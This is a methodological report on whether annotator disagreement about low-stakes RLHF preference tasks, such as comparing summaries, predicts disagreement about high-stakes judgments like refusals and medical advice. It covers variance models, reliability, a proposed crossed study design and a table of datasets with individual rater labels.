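# Whether disagreement on low-stakes preference tasks predicts disagreement on high-stakes ones

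## What would it mean for low-stakes disagreement to predict high-stakes disagreement?

Companies train AI chatbots partly by paying people to read two or more answers from a model and mark the best one, then adjusting the model to produce more of what those people liked. This report calls these people raters, though much of the literature calls them annotators or labellers. Raters often disagree, partly because of preference heterogeneity, which means lasting differences in what people prefer rather than mistakes or passing moods. Most of what researchers know about preference heterogeneity comes from tasks where the answer matters little, such as picking the clearer of two summaries. Developers worry more about disagreements over when a model should refuse a request, whether its medical advice is safe, and how it should talk about politics.

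Suppose a team has a large set of summary ratings and is about to decide what its model should refuse. The ratings might be the 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts that OpenAI collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) and released publicly. When two labellers saw the same pair of summaries, they picked the same one 72% of the time. The team wants to know how divided people will be over, say, a question about how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Collecting new ratings on such questions costs money, which the team could save if the summary ratings it already has predict that disagreement.

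### How ratings become a training signal

Stiennon and colleagues worked in three steps that later systems kept. First, labellers compared summaries two at a time. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that reads a post and a summary and returns a score, to give the higher score to the summary people had chosen. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to tune the summarising model towards high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to requests of every kind and called the result InstructGPT. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one of several training stages, with AI models supplying some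 of the preference data, though outsiders do not know how much for the latest systems.

For each comparison, the reward model's training penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where *x* is the post, *r* is the reward model's score and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula stands for the rater. Imagine that 72 of 100 raters prefer summary A to summary B, and that all hundred labels go into training. The penalty is smallest when σ of the score gap equals 0.72, which puts A ahead of B by ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94. The gap comes out at 0.94 if every rater is a little unsure and would pick A on 72 days out of 100. It also comes out at 0.94 if 72 people always pick A and 28 always pick B. A developer who looks only at the scores cannot tell a hesitant crowd from a divided one.

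Taking a majority vote before training discards more information, because A wins and the data look as if all hundred had agreed. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some social groups. Even without a vote, the formula above merges people's preferences. *Differential Voting* (2026) describes RLHF as "implicit preference aggregation", in which a team that picks a loss function also picks a rule for combining opinions.

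Merging labellers' answers can be useful. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. This is an improvement if the researchers' choice is correct, which is a fair assumption for summaries because the researchers had defined the standard. It is much harder to say whose choice should count as correct for a refusal.

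Often each comparison has only one label, so there is nothing to merge. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. They drew only 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool, and disagreement can show up only in those questions. Ouyang and colleagues also had a single contractor label most comparisons, to save money, and acknowledged that the average preference may be the wrong target where labellers disagree. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either have one rater per item or provide only consensus answers. To study disagreement, the team needs each rater's individual judgments, stored with a code for the rater.

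### Four claims in one question

Even with those labels in hand, "predict" could mean at least four things.

The simplest interpretation, the task-rate claim, is that one task's overall disagreement rate predicts another's. Labellers disagreed on 28% of shared summary comparisons, so the claim implies a similar rate for refusals. If true, it would help the team decide how many raters to hire. Two matching averages don't establish the claim, though they can make it easy to believe. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time on a far wider mix of requests, almost the same as the 72% for summaries, but sensitive topics came up only occasionally in that mix.

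The claim about individual raters is that someone who departs from the average on one task will also do so on another. Anyone who screens raters relies on some version of this claim. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly for their agreement with the researchers on a test task, expecting good performance on the test to carry over to the real work.

The group claim is that the same groups split on both tasks. For example, if older and younger raters differ over summaries, they would also differ over refusals. This claim is easy to confuse with the person claim. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, reports that the effects of group identity depend on the task and warns against inferring individuals' views from their groups. Two age groups can differ by a few points on both tasks even if most of their members change position relative to other raters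 between tasks, and individuals can be perfectly consistent across tasks even if no demographic label predicts their ratings.

The item claim, which is about the questions rather than the people, holds that a model that has learned to spot contested items on one task would also spot them on another. The team could then send those items to more raters. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) studies the problem within tasks, where some items get near-perfect agreement and others get widely varied ratings. A detector trained on summaries may have learned that people disagree when two summaries are equally vague, but it is not obvious how that would help it predict disagreement about a request for advice on picking locks.

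An example with four hypothetical raters shows that the task-rate claim and the person claim need not both be true. Each rater judges ten pairs of summaries and ten possible refusals. On each item, at most one rater disagrees with the other three, and the table shows how often each rater does so.

| Rater | Summaries | Refusals, case 1 | Refusals, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 2 |
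| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Items with a split | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The disagreement rate here is the share of items on which the four are not unanimous. In case 1 it is 40% for both summaries and refusals, so the task-rate forecast is perfect. The person claim fails, however, because Ana dissented most on summaries but always sided with the majority on refusals, where Dev, who never dissented on summaries, dissented most. In case 2 the person claim holds even though the rate doubles. On refusals, as on summaries, Ana dissents most, Ben comes next, and Chloe and Dev never dissent. The totals do not show which requests caused the splits, so the item claim could be true or false in both cases.

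Disagreement counts from real data need to be checked for blank answers. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a rater who named a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, and much of the rater's apparent disagreement came from not answering.

### What stakes are, and what tends to come with them

The stakes of a judgment depend on how much harm a wrong answer does, whether anyone can undo it, and who suffers it. A poor summary of a Reddit post wastes a minute of the reader's time, and the reader can correct the mistake by opening the post. Stiennon and colleagues call such mistakes "fairly low-risk and easy to spot". Bad advice about a drug dose can kill the person who asked, and instructions for making a poison can harm people who never used the chatbot. A needless refusal also harms the person it turns away, so wrongly refusing and wrongly complying both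 matter on a refusal task.

The stakes of a decision depend more on its setting than on its topic. Summarising a patient's notes for a surgeon is a high-stakes task, while declining to write a rude limerick is not. Raters often cannot see the setting. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", then dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the output. Raters' own stakes also hardly change from task to task, since a bad refusal has no consequences for the labeller, so they mostly have to imagine the stakes.

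Suppose the team does collect refusal ratings and finds more disagreement than it found on summaries. Attributing the increase to the stakes could well be a mistake, because high-stakes tasks usually differ from low-stakes ones in other ways.

How often raters agree depends partly on how close the options are. On the hardest summary comparisons, between two fairly random outputs of the same model, the OpenAI researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time. On the easiest, between a model's output and a human-written summary, they agreed about 80% of the time. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. All of this variation occurred within one low-stakes task, so a large gap in agreement between domains could arise without any effect of stakes. Close options also produce ties, which Xu and colleagues distinguish from disagreement. Raters who all mark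 a tie agree that they have no preference.

Written guidelines matter at least as much. Developers tend to give raters detailed rules about harm and looser ones about style. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how UCLA researchers sorting television programmes by violence worked so hard for agreement that *America's Funniest Home Videos* landed in the same category as an action crime show. The raters agreed on a classification that few viewers would have accepted. A low disagreement rate on a harm task may therefore reflect little more than the rules the raters were given. Instructions can also reverse a rater's answer. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so one person could prefer opposite replies to the same dangerous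 request without changing their mind. In the data behind *Constitutional AI* (2022), the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were collected separately, and for harmlessness the workers also had to write prompts likely to draw out a harmful reply. A difference between those two sets could come from the prompts, the instructions or the subject.

The expertise a question requires affects who answers it. The InstructGPT labellers were generally told to skip items they lacked the knowledge to judge, so the people who answer a medical question may not be the ones who rated recipes. Two doctors who disagree about a dose are probably not guessing, though two laypeople might be.

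Most people have moral content in mind when they say "stakes", but the two are separate. Kraus and Kroll use a scale that runs from content anyone can observe, such as a word count, through patterns that guidelines can mostly define, to judgments that draw on a rater's own background and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. A task's position on this scale doesn't determine its stakes. Checking the dose on a label against the prescription is close to pure observation, and a mistake can be fatal. Judging a meeting summary is subjective by their account, but a bad judgment rarely harms anyone.

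To isolate the effect of stakes, a study would have to show the same raters the same two answers under the same instructions and change only the consequences, for instance by telling them in one condition that the text is for a quiz night and in the other that it is for a hospital leaflet.

### Reasons to expect transfer, and to doubt it

The argument that low-stakes disagreement predicts high-stakes disagreement depends on raters bringing the same traits to both kinds of task. A strict rater may give low scores to both summaries and medical advice. A cautious rater may dislike both a summary that guesses and an answer that takes a risk. A rater who prefers short text may choose a two-line refusal over a page of careful help, and will then look cautious in the data without being cautious.

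There is some evidence that people have general traits of taste. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, asked two groups of 100 people how appealing they found 88 everyday images and 88 everyday sounds. They scored each person's typicality as the correlation between that person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. People with typical taste in images tended to have typical taste in sounds. The correlation was 0.24 in one group and 0.33 in the other, or 0.37 and 0.52 after correcting for unreliable measurement. Squaring the uncorrected correlations shows that typicality in images accounts for 6 to 11% of the variation in typicality in sounds. A small version of the person claim therefore holds modestly between these two tasks, but neither had anything at stake.

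The evidence on strictness is more mixed. In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (Borman, 1977), 146 college students watched videotapes of people performing two jobs. Students were consistently lenient or severe within a job, but not from one job to the other. Their tendencies to let a general impression influence every score and to bunch scores in a narrow part of the scale carried over reasonably well. *Stability of Rater Leniency* (1995) found leniency relatively stable across three studies of real staff appraisals. Perhaps people keep a steady level of strictness in a familiar role but adjust it for a new one.

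A strict rater who takes a point off every answer still makes the same choice between any two. This kind of strictness can affect scores, or yes-or-no verdicts such as "is this safe?", but not the pairwise comparisons that reward models mostly learn from. Only traits that favour one kind of answer over another, such as a taste for brevity, can carry over to those comparisons.

The evidence for broader traits is weaker. Hepler and Albarracín proposed in 2013 that people differ in a general tendency to like or dislike things, regardless of what they are. FORRT's *Attitudes without objects*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt and records it as failed. Consistent behaviour within a single task is also weak evidence of a trait. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* found raters who differed consistently across items, but cautioned against treating this as a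 stable feature of personality.

Low-stakes disagreement may not predict high-stakes disagreement, mainly because the tasks call on different considerations. A rater comparing summaries thinks about coverage, accuracy and clarity. A rater judging a refusal has to think about who is asking, what they might do with the answer, and whether adults should be free to decide such things for themselves. Someone's views on personal freedom may have no connection to their views on clear prose. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that preferences vary with the type of task, the user's expertise and the situation. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* adds that variation in legal, political and medical decisions may come from conflicting interests, which two readers of a Reddit summary seldom have.

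A rater's choice may not record the same kind of judgment in low-stakes and high-stakes tasks. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons give raters no way to separate what they personally prefer from what they think is good for the public. The two rarely conflict when raters compare summaries, but they easily conflict when raters judge refusals. For example, a rater may want the model to answer a question about painkillers for her but not for everyone who asks.

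## How would the link be measured?

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes psychologists' standard procedure for finding out whether an easy test can replace a more laborious one. The investigator gives people the test, separately measures the same people on the outcome that matters, called the criterion, and computes the correlation between the two. Psychologists treat a high correlation as evidence of criterion validity. One of the paper's examples is a multiple-choice spelling test that might replace dictation. For the team with the summary ratings, summaries are the test and refusals are the criterion.

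Measuring the link requires one number per person on each task, such as how often a rater marks answers as safe. A weak correlation between the two tasks could mean that the tendency doesn't carry over, or that it carries over perfectly but the study measured it badly. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need a model of what goes into a rating.

### The parts of a rating

Suppose rater *p* scores item *i* on occasion *o*. The score is a sum of five parts:

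$$X_{pio} = \mu + b_i + a_p + c_{pi} + e_{pio}$$

Here μ is the task mean, *b* the item effect, *a* the rater effect, *c* the rater-by-item interaction and *e* the occasion noise. For example, suppose Ana scores the safety of medical answers from 1 to 7, and the average score is 5 (μ = 5). An answer about ibuprofen is worse than most, which takes off 1 (*b* = −1). Ana is strict, which takes off another 0.5 (*a* = −0.5), but she worries less than other people about painkillers, which adds 1 (*c* = 1). She is in a good mood, which adds 0.5 (*e* = 0.5), so she gives the answer a 5.

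Each effect is a departure from an average, and if the effects are unrelated their variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}\times\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{occasion}}$$

Item variance causes no disagreement, because an item's quality shifts every rater's score by the same amount. Disagreement comes from the rater, interaction and occasion variances. When two raters score the same item, the average squared gap between their scores is twice the sum of these three variances. For yes-or-no verdicts coded as 1 and 0, the squared gap is 1 when the raters disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is the share of rater pairs that disagree.

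Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) built a similar model for data labelling in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found evidence of all four kinds of variation in a dataset with several annotators per item. They also showed that what counts as error depends on the question. A rater who consistently marks a true claim about vitamin D as false is making an error. But if she is judging whether a joke is offensive, her consistent answer may be correct for her, and only the occasion noise is error. Preference heterogeneity consists of the lasting parts, *a* and *c*.

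A researcher can separate the rater-by-item interaction from occasion noise only by asking the same person about the same item twice. The average squared difference between the two answers is twice the occasion variance, as long as the rater doesn't just repeat the first answer from memory.

In pairwise choices the rater effect cancels out, which leaves weights, such as how much more a rater favours the longer answer than other people do. In the model, a weight on length is the part of the interaction that varies systematically with the item's length.

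The four claims from the previous section need different quantities.

| Claim | What to compare between tasks |
|---|---|
| Task-rate | The disagreement rate, which depends on the sum of the rater, interaction and occasion variances |
| Person | Each rater's effect, or weight on some feature, correlated over raters |
| Group | The gap between groups in their average effect or weight |
| Item | The spread of answers on each item, against the spread that a model trained on the other task predicts |

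The item effect *b* measures how good an answer is. It is not part of the item claim, which concerns contested answers, meaning those on which the interactions vary widely.

### Variance shares and reliability

A source's variance share is its variance divided by the total variance. These shares vary widely between studies. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) gave three Bangla speakers a very low-stakes task, scoring how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Leaving aside differences between the models, differences in the raters' average scores accounted for 29.1% of the variance, and the rater-by-item interaction accounted for another 22.9%. One rater's average score was 2.86 out of 5 and another's was 4.35. Three people are far too few to estimate how much raters in general differ, but the example shows how large rater effects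 can be on a five-point scale with little guidance.

A rater effect is easier to see in an average of many ratings than in a single rating. Reliability measures how much easier. If a rater effect has a variance share of *s*, the average of *n* judgments has reliability

$$R_n = \frac{n s}{1 + (n-1)s}$$

Averaging a rater's judgments reduces the noise but keeps the rater effect, so reliability rises with the number of judgments. If the rater effect accounts for 10% of the variance in single judgments, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.10 for one judgment, 0.53 for the average of ten and 0.85 for the average of fifty.

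The formula covers one source of noise at a time, but a rating has several, and generalizability theory handles them together. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, date the theory's first article to 1963. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965), in *Generalizability of Scores Influenced by Multiple Sources of Variance*, extended it to measurements that vary in more than one respect. Their example is a person's weight, taken at 11 in the morning by Nurse Thompson on the scales in Dr King's office. They call the time, the scales and the nurse facets. Anyone who would have accepted a reading from another nurse at another hour is treating this one as a sample from a "universe" of acceptable readings. The person's average over that universe is the universe score. The coefficient of generalizability is the variance of universe scores divided by the expected variance of observed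 scores, so it works like a reliability coefficient.

Researchers who use the theory first run a generalizability study to estimate the variances, then use the estimates in a decision study to work out how many items, raters or occasions a later measurement needs. In their decision study, Sadab and Sakhawat found that three raters could never rank the eight models reliably, even with 500,000 sentences. With 290 sentences, a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, because the raters disagreed about which models were better and only adding raters can average out that disagreement. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the same methods to AI models that grade essays.

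Generalizability theory also makes the team's problem easier to state. Gleser and colleagues describe an investigator who measures job proficiency with a fixed set of tasks and wants to generalise over occasions, but not to other tasks. Similarly, a reliability of 0.95 calculated from summary ratings would show only that the raters would behave the same way on more summaries. Generalising to refusals requires measuring the same people on both tasks.

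### How noise hides a link

Suppose someone does measure the same people on both tasks. Noise in either measurement makes the correlation smaller than it should be. Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, credits Charles Spearman with showing in 1904 how to correct for this. The observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_A \times R_B}$$

where *R* with subscript *A* or *B* is the reliability of the measurement on that task. The reasoning takes two steps. If the noise on one task is unrelated to the noise on the other, it adds nothing on average to the covariance, which is the top of the correlation formula. It does inflate both standard deviations, which are at the bottom. A true correlation of 0.5 looks like 0.45 if both reliabilities are 0.9, and like 0.10 if both are 0.2. Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*,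 adds a warning that is easy to forget: collecting more observations of the same quality doesn't close the gap. A larger sample of people only gives a more precise estimate of the shrunken correlation.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities undoes the shrinkage caused by measurement noise, as in the corrected figures for taste in images and sounds. According to Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, the correction helps show whether a correlation is low because of noise or because two things are unrelated, but it is unsuitable for significance tests and doesn't make up for imprecise measurement. When reliabilities are very low, the correction becomes useless, since dividing 0.03 by 0.02 gives an impossible correlation of 1.5.

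### Physicians' leniency

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, includes physicians' yes-or-no judgments on whether a model's response met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians, about 327 each. They estimated a variance of 0.0043 between physicians (2.4% of the total), 0.0286 between criteria and 0.1477 from everything else.

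That share sounds negligible, but 327 judgments are enough to measure leniency well:

$$R_{327} = \frac{327 \times 0.024}{1 + 326 \times 0.024} \approx 0.89$$

The figure may be a little high, because it treats each physician's judgments as independent, and two judgments about the same response probably aren't. If the same physicians had also graded several hundred summaries with the same reliability, and leniency carried over perfectly, their averages on the two tasks would correlate at about 0.89. A researcher could then fairly report that the person claim holds for leniency.

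The team would gain very little from it. The square root of 0.0043 is 0.066, so a typical physician's pass rate is about 7 percentage points above or below the average. On average, 22.0% of physician pairs disagree about a response. By the rule above, differences in leniency contribute twice 0.0043, or 0.86 percentage points, to that rate. If every physician were equally lenient, disagreement would fall from 22.0% to 21.1%.

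Knowing who is lenient doesn't help much in predicting how often individual pairs disagree either. If one physician is stricter than average by 0.066 and another is more lenient by the same amount, the gap between them is 0.131 and its square is 0.017. The model therefore predicts that they disagree on 22.9% of responses, compared with 21.1% for two equally lenient physicians. So even if leniency transferred perfectly from low-stakes to high-stakes tasks, it would predict few of the disagreements.

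Most of the disagreement comes from the remaining 81.8% of the variance. Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call the rater effect level noise and the interaction pattern noise. Borgohain and Mariathas use these terms and describe the 81.8% as pattern noise plus occasion noise. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the figure also includes differences between good and bad responses that both physicians noticed. We can roughly remove these differences using the disagreement rate. Half of 0.220 is 0.110, the variance among physicians judging the same case. Subtracting 0.0043 for leniency leaves 0.106 for interaction and occasion noise together, or about 58% of the total variance. The other 0.042 in the residual comes from differences between cases.

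No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell how much of the 58% is occasion noise and how much is interaction. If it is mostly occasion noise, no other task could predict it. If it is mostly interaction, summary ratings could predict some of it, but only the parts that come from something that affects both tasks, such as a rater's dislike of vague answers.

### People's weight on length

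Leniency is easy to measure but predicts little. The weights that matter in pairwise choices may predict more, but they are much harder to measure for each person. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI models, who had a median of six conversations each. At the start of a conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers used these scores to estimate how much weight each person gave to twelve features, including length, relevance and refusal language.

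They then split each person's conversations at random into two halves, estimated the weights again in each half, and correlated the two sets of weights across people. The correlation averaged 0.021 over the features. Because both halves contain the same kind of conversation from the same person, this correlation is the reliability of a weight estimated from about three conversations.

Now imagine that one half had been summaries and the other half refusals, and that people's true weights were identical on both. The attenuation formula gives

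$$r_{\text{observed}} = 1 \times \sqrt{0.021 \times 0.021} = 0.021$$

Perfect transfer would look like no transfer at all. To have an 80% chance of telling a small correlation *r* from zero at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{r^2} = \frac{7.85}{r^2}$$

people. For a correlation of 0.021 that is about 17,800 people, and for 0.020 about 19,600. If the true correlation were 0.5 instead of 1, the observed one would be about 0.01 and the study would need some 71,000. A correlation near zero in a dataset the size of PRISM is therefore no evidence against transfer.

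Length is easier to measure than the other features. In simulations with realistic differences between people, Chen and colleagues found an expected split-half correlation of 0.044 for length, which would take about 4,000 people to detect. More conversations per person would also help. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.044 from three conversations rises to 0.5 after about 65 and to 0.8 after about 260, though few volunteers would hold 260 conversations on each of two tasks.

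### Estimating the covariance directly

A mixed model is a better analysis because it skips the step that goes wrong, computing a separate weight for each person. It treats people's weights as draws from a distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from everyone's ratings at once. Chen and colleagues fitted one to the same PRISM data and estimated an average weight on length of 0.23 and a standard deviation between people of 0.17, in units of each person's own spread of ratings. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people rate longer answers lower, other things equal.

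The mixed model gives strong evidence of lasting differences between people, even though the halves barely correlate. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a model with these differences fits the data than one without them, was 103. In 100 simulated datasets with no lasting differences, it never rose above 5.7. The researchers also simulated 50 datasets with differences of the estimated size, a standard deviation of 0.171. The model detected the differences in all 50 and estimated their standard deviation at 0.172 on average.

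The mixed model does better because it accounts for how much each conversation can reveal about a person's preferences. If someone saw four answers of nearly equal length, their response reveals almost nothing about how much weight they put on length. An ordinary correlation counts that person's noisy estimate as heavily as anyone else's, while the mixed model gives it little influence. The mixed model also estimates the noise separately, so the noise no longer inflates the correlation's denominator.

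With two tasks, each person has a weight *w* on summaries (A) and another on refusals (B). The model estimates the spread of each and the covariance between them, and the true correlation follows:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{\text{cov}(w_A, w_B)}{\text{SD}(w_A) \times \text{SD}(w_B)}$$

Generalizability theory has a multivariate form that works the same way. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses it to estimate variances within each fixed category, and covariances between categories for the people who appear in all of them. Here, summaries and refusals would be the fixed categories, which is more suitable than treating both as random samples from one pool of tasks.

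The result in PRISM depends on the mixed model's assumptions. When Chen and colleagues used a method with fewer assumptions, the 95% interval for the variance of people's weights on length ran from −10.2 to 19.9 squared rating points, which includes zero. A covariance between two small quantities is also harder to estimate than a single variance, and their paper didn't try to estimate covariance across tasks. Researchers who plan to do this should first simulate data with a known correlation between tasks and check that the model recovers it.

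### A study that would answer the question

The direct study would have every rater judge the same items, a crossed design that Gleser and colleagues call "matched" data. Crossing is necessary for the person claim, and it also saves money by reducing the number of judgments needed. When all raters see the same items, differences between items can't make one rater look stricter than another. With the HealthBench variances, a physician needs about 160 judgments for a leniency score with a reliability of 0.8 if each physician sees different items, but only about 100 if they all see the same ones.

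To vary the stakes within a topic, the study could use four sets of items. Two would cover medicine, with the same kinds of question and answer, but one set would be labelled as text for a quiz and the other as text for patients. The other two would cover everyday documents, such as a summary of a lease for someone who is curious about it and for someone about to sign it. A rater shouldn't judge the same answer at both levels of stakes, because they would remember their first judgment. Each answer would appear as low-stakes to half the raters and high-stakes to the other half, so each half would form its own crossed design. Raters would also say how much harm they thought a bad answer could do, to check that they had noticed the difference in stakes.

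The four sets help separate the effect of stakes from the effect of topic. Suppose caution on low-stakes medical items correlates at 0.8 with caution on high-stakes medical items, but at only 0.2 with caution on low-stakes everyday items. Then changing the topic weakens the link much more than raising the stakes does. Researchers who compared only everyday summaries with medical refusals would find a low correlation and might well attribute it to the stakes.

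Both tasks must also use the same answer format. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), when annotators scored aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, extreme scores made up anywhere from 10% to 81% of an annotator's scores. When they chose between two options, the share of wins they gave to the option labelled A varied only from 53% to 70%. If annotators scored summaries but chose between refusals, the difference in format alone could hide a tendency common to both tasks.

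Using one format throughout creates the opposite risk. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that every test measures both a trait and a method. They reprint data from the 1930s in which schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78. A word-association test of the same four traits correlated with the matching ratings at only 0.10 to 0.16. The high correlations mostly reflected the use of the same kind of form for all four ratings. The direct study therefore needs both yes-or-no verdicts and pairwise choices in every set. A taste for caution can appear in both formats, and the most convincing evidence would be a correlation between a rater's verdicts on low-stakes items and the same rater's choices on high-stakes ones.

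The options also need to be equally close in every set. A separate group could score how different the two answers in each pair are, and the sets could be matched on those scores. Matching them by how often pilot raters split would make the disagreement rates equal by construction and spoil the task-rate comparison. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement on overall similarity was only 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a study of this link should average several people's scores for each pair.

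The same paper has a good procedure for repeats, in which annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. They also saw a few pairs of identical responses, included to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of which actions people want from a robot, repeated the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant, so their consistency can be compared. The direct study could repeat 15 items in each set about two weeks later.

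Each rater would give 100 verdicts and make 50 choices in each of the four sets, plus the 60 repeats, for a total of 660 judgments. At a minute each, these would take 11 hours, spread over several sessions.

How many raters the study needs depends on what it has to show. If leniency has a reliability of 0.8 on both tasks, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as 0.24, and about 130 raters are enough to tell it from zero. But a correlation that is merely above zero is little use to the team, which needs to know roughly how large it is. The 95% interval around an observed correlation extends about

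$$\frac{1.96 \times (1 - r^2)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

on each side. To know the true correlation to within 0.1, the study must know the observed one to within 0.08. In the worst case, when *r* is zero, that takes (1.96/0.08)², or about 600 raters. This ignores uncertainty in the reliabilities themselves, so 600 is a minimum. The weights on features would probably have a lower reliability from only 50 choices, and a mixed model would have to estimate their correlation, with the simulation check setting the number of raters.

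The researchers should decide how to interpret the result before they collect any data. A true correlation of 0.3 is a reasonable dividing line, because below it one tendency accounts for less than 9% of the variation in the other. They would accept the person claim if the whole 95% interval lies above 0.3, reject it if the whole interval lies below 0.3, and leave it undecided if the interval includes 0.3. With 600 raters, the study would nearly always reach the right verdict if the true correlation were 0.5 or more, or 0.1 or less. Between those values, the result would often be undecided.

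HealthBench shows why finding a correlation isn't enough for the team. The study should also test whether a rater's low-stakes answers improve forecasts of that rater's answers to held-out high-stakes items, compared with a good pooled model that uses the items but ignores who the rater is. An improvement of one percentage point in correct forecasts might be a sensible minimum. If the study finds the correlation but the forecasts don't improve, people do carry the tendency from one task to another, but the team should still pay for refusal ratings.

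The same data would test the group claim for any groups large enough to compare. They would also test the item claim, since hundreds of people would have judged every item, enough to show quite precisely which items divide them. The task-rate claim needs a different study, because four sets of items give only four disagreement rates, and by the same calculation, detecting a correlation of 0.5 between rates takes about 30 tasks. Each task would need a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, but the raters could be different people every time.

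## Which datasets record each rater's answer, and are their figures comparable?

Until someone runs such a study, the team with the summary ratings has to use data collected for other purposes. The low-stakes datasets are OpenAI's summary comparisons and two collections of ratings on general chatbot requests. One of these collections, MultiPref, has four ratings for each pair of answers, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the subject. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses it to train reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues describe the other collection in *HelpSteer2*. They hired about 1,000 Americans to score answers one at a time.

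Three datasets include material on values and politics. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked to chatbots and scored the replies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) released Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. In OpenAI's CoVal, people rank answers to contentious questions. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, which covers four language tasks, including rewriting text and judging offensiveness.

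For high-stakes tasks, *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues) provides safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and HealthBench includes the physicians' grades that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed. A dash in the table marks an unconfirmed detail.

| Dataset | Domain | Raters | Items | Ratings per item | Answer format | Public rater codes | Same raters in several domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
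| OpenAI summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries of Reddit posts | Trained contractors | 64,832 comparisons | Usually 1 | Choice between two | – | No |
| MultiPref, described in *ResponseRank* | General requests | 227 crowdworkers and graduates | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Choice and its strength, overall and on three qualities | Yes | Partly: helpfulness and harmlessness |
| HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues | General requests | About 1,000 in the US | 21,362 answers | 3 to 5, before filtering | Five scores from 0 to 4 | – | No |
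| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | Everyday, personal and controversial topics | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 68,371 scored answers | 1 | Slider, 1 to 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | General requests in several languages | Balanced samples from five countries | 233,319 comparisons | 10 or more for 2,582 sets of answers | Choice of favourite | Yes | – |
| CoVal, OpenAI | Contentious questions | 1,012, about a third in the US | 18,384 assessments, each of four answers | Several | Two rankings, plus a veto | Yes | Yes: safety and general topics |
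| POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens | Question answering, rewriting, politeness, offensiveness | 1,484, matched to the US population | 45,000 ratings | – | Varies by task | – | – |
| DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues | Safety of conversations | 123 in the US, 104 after checks | 350 conversations | 104 | Yes, no or unsure, on 16 criteria | Yes | Yes: racial, political, medical and other topics |
| HealthBench grades | Medical advice | 186 physicians | 60,896 judgments | 2 or more on shared cases | Yes or no to a written criterion | Yes | No |

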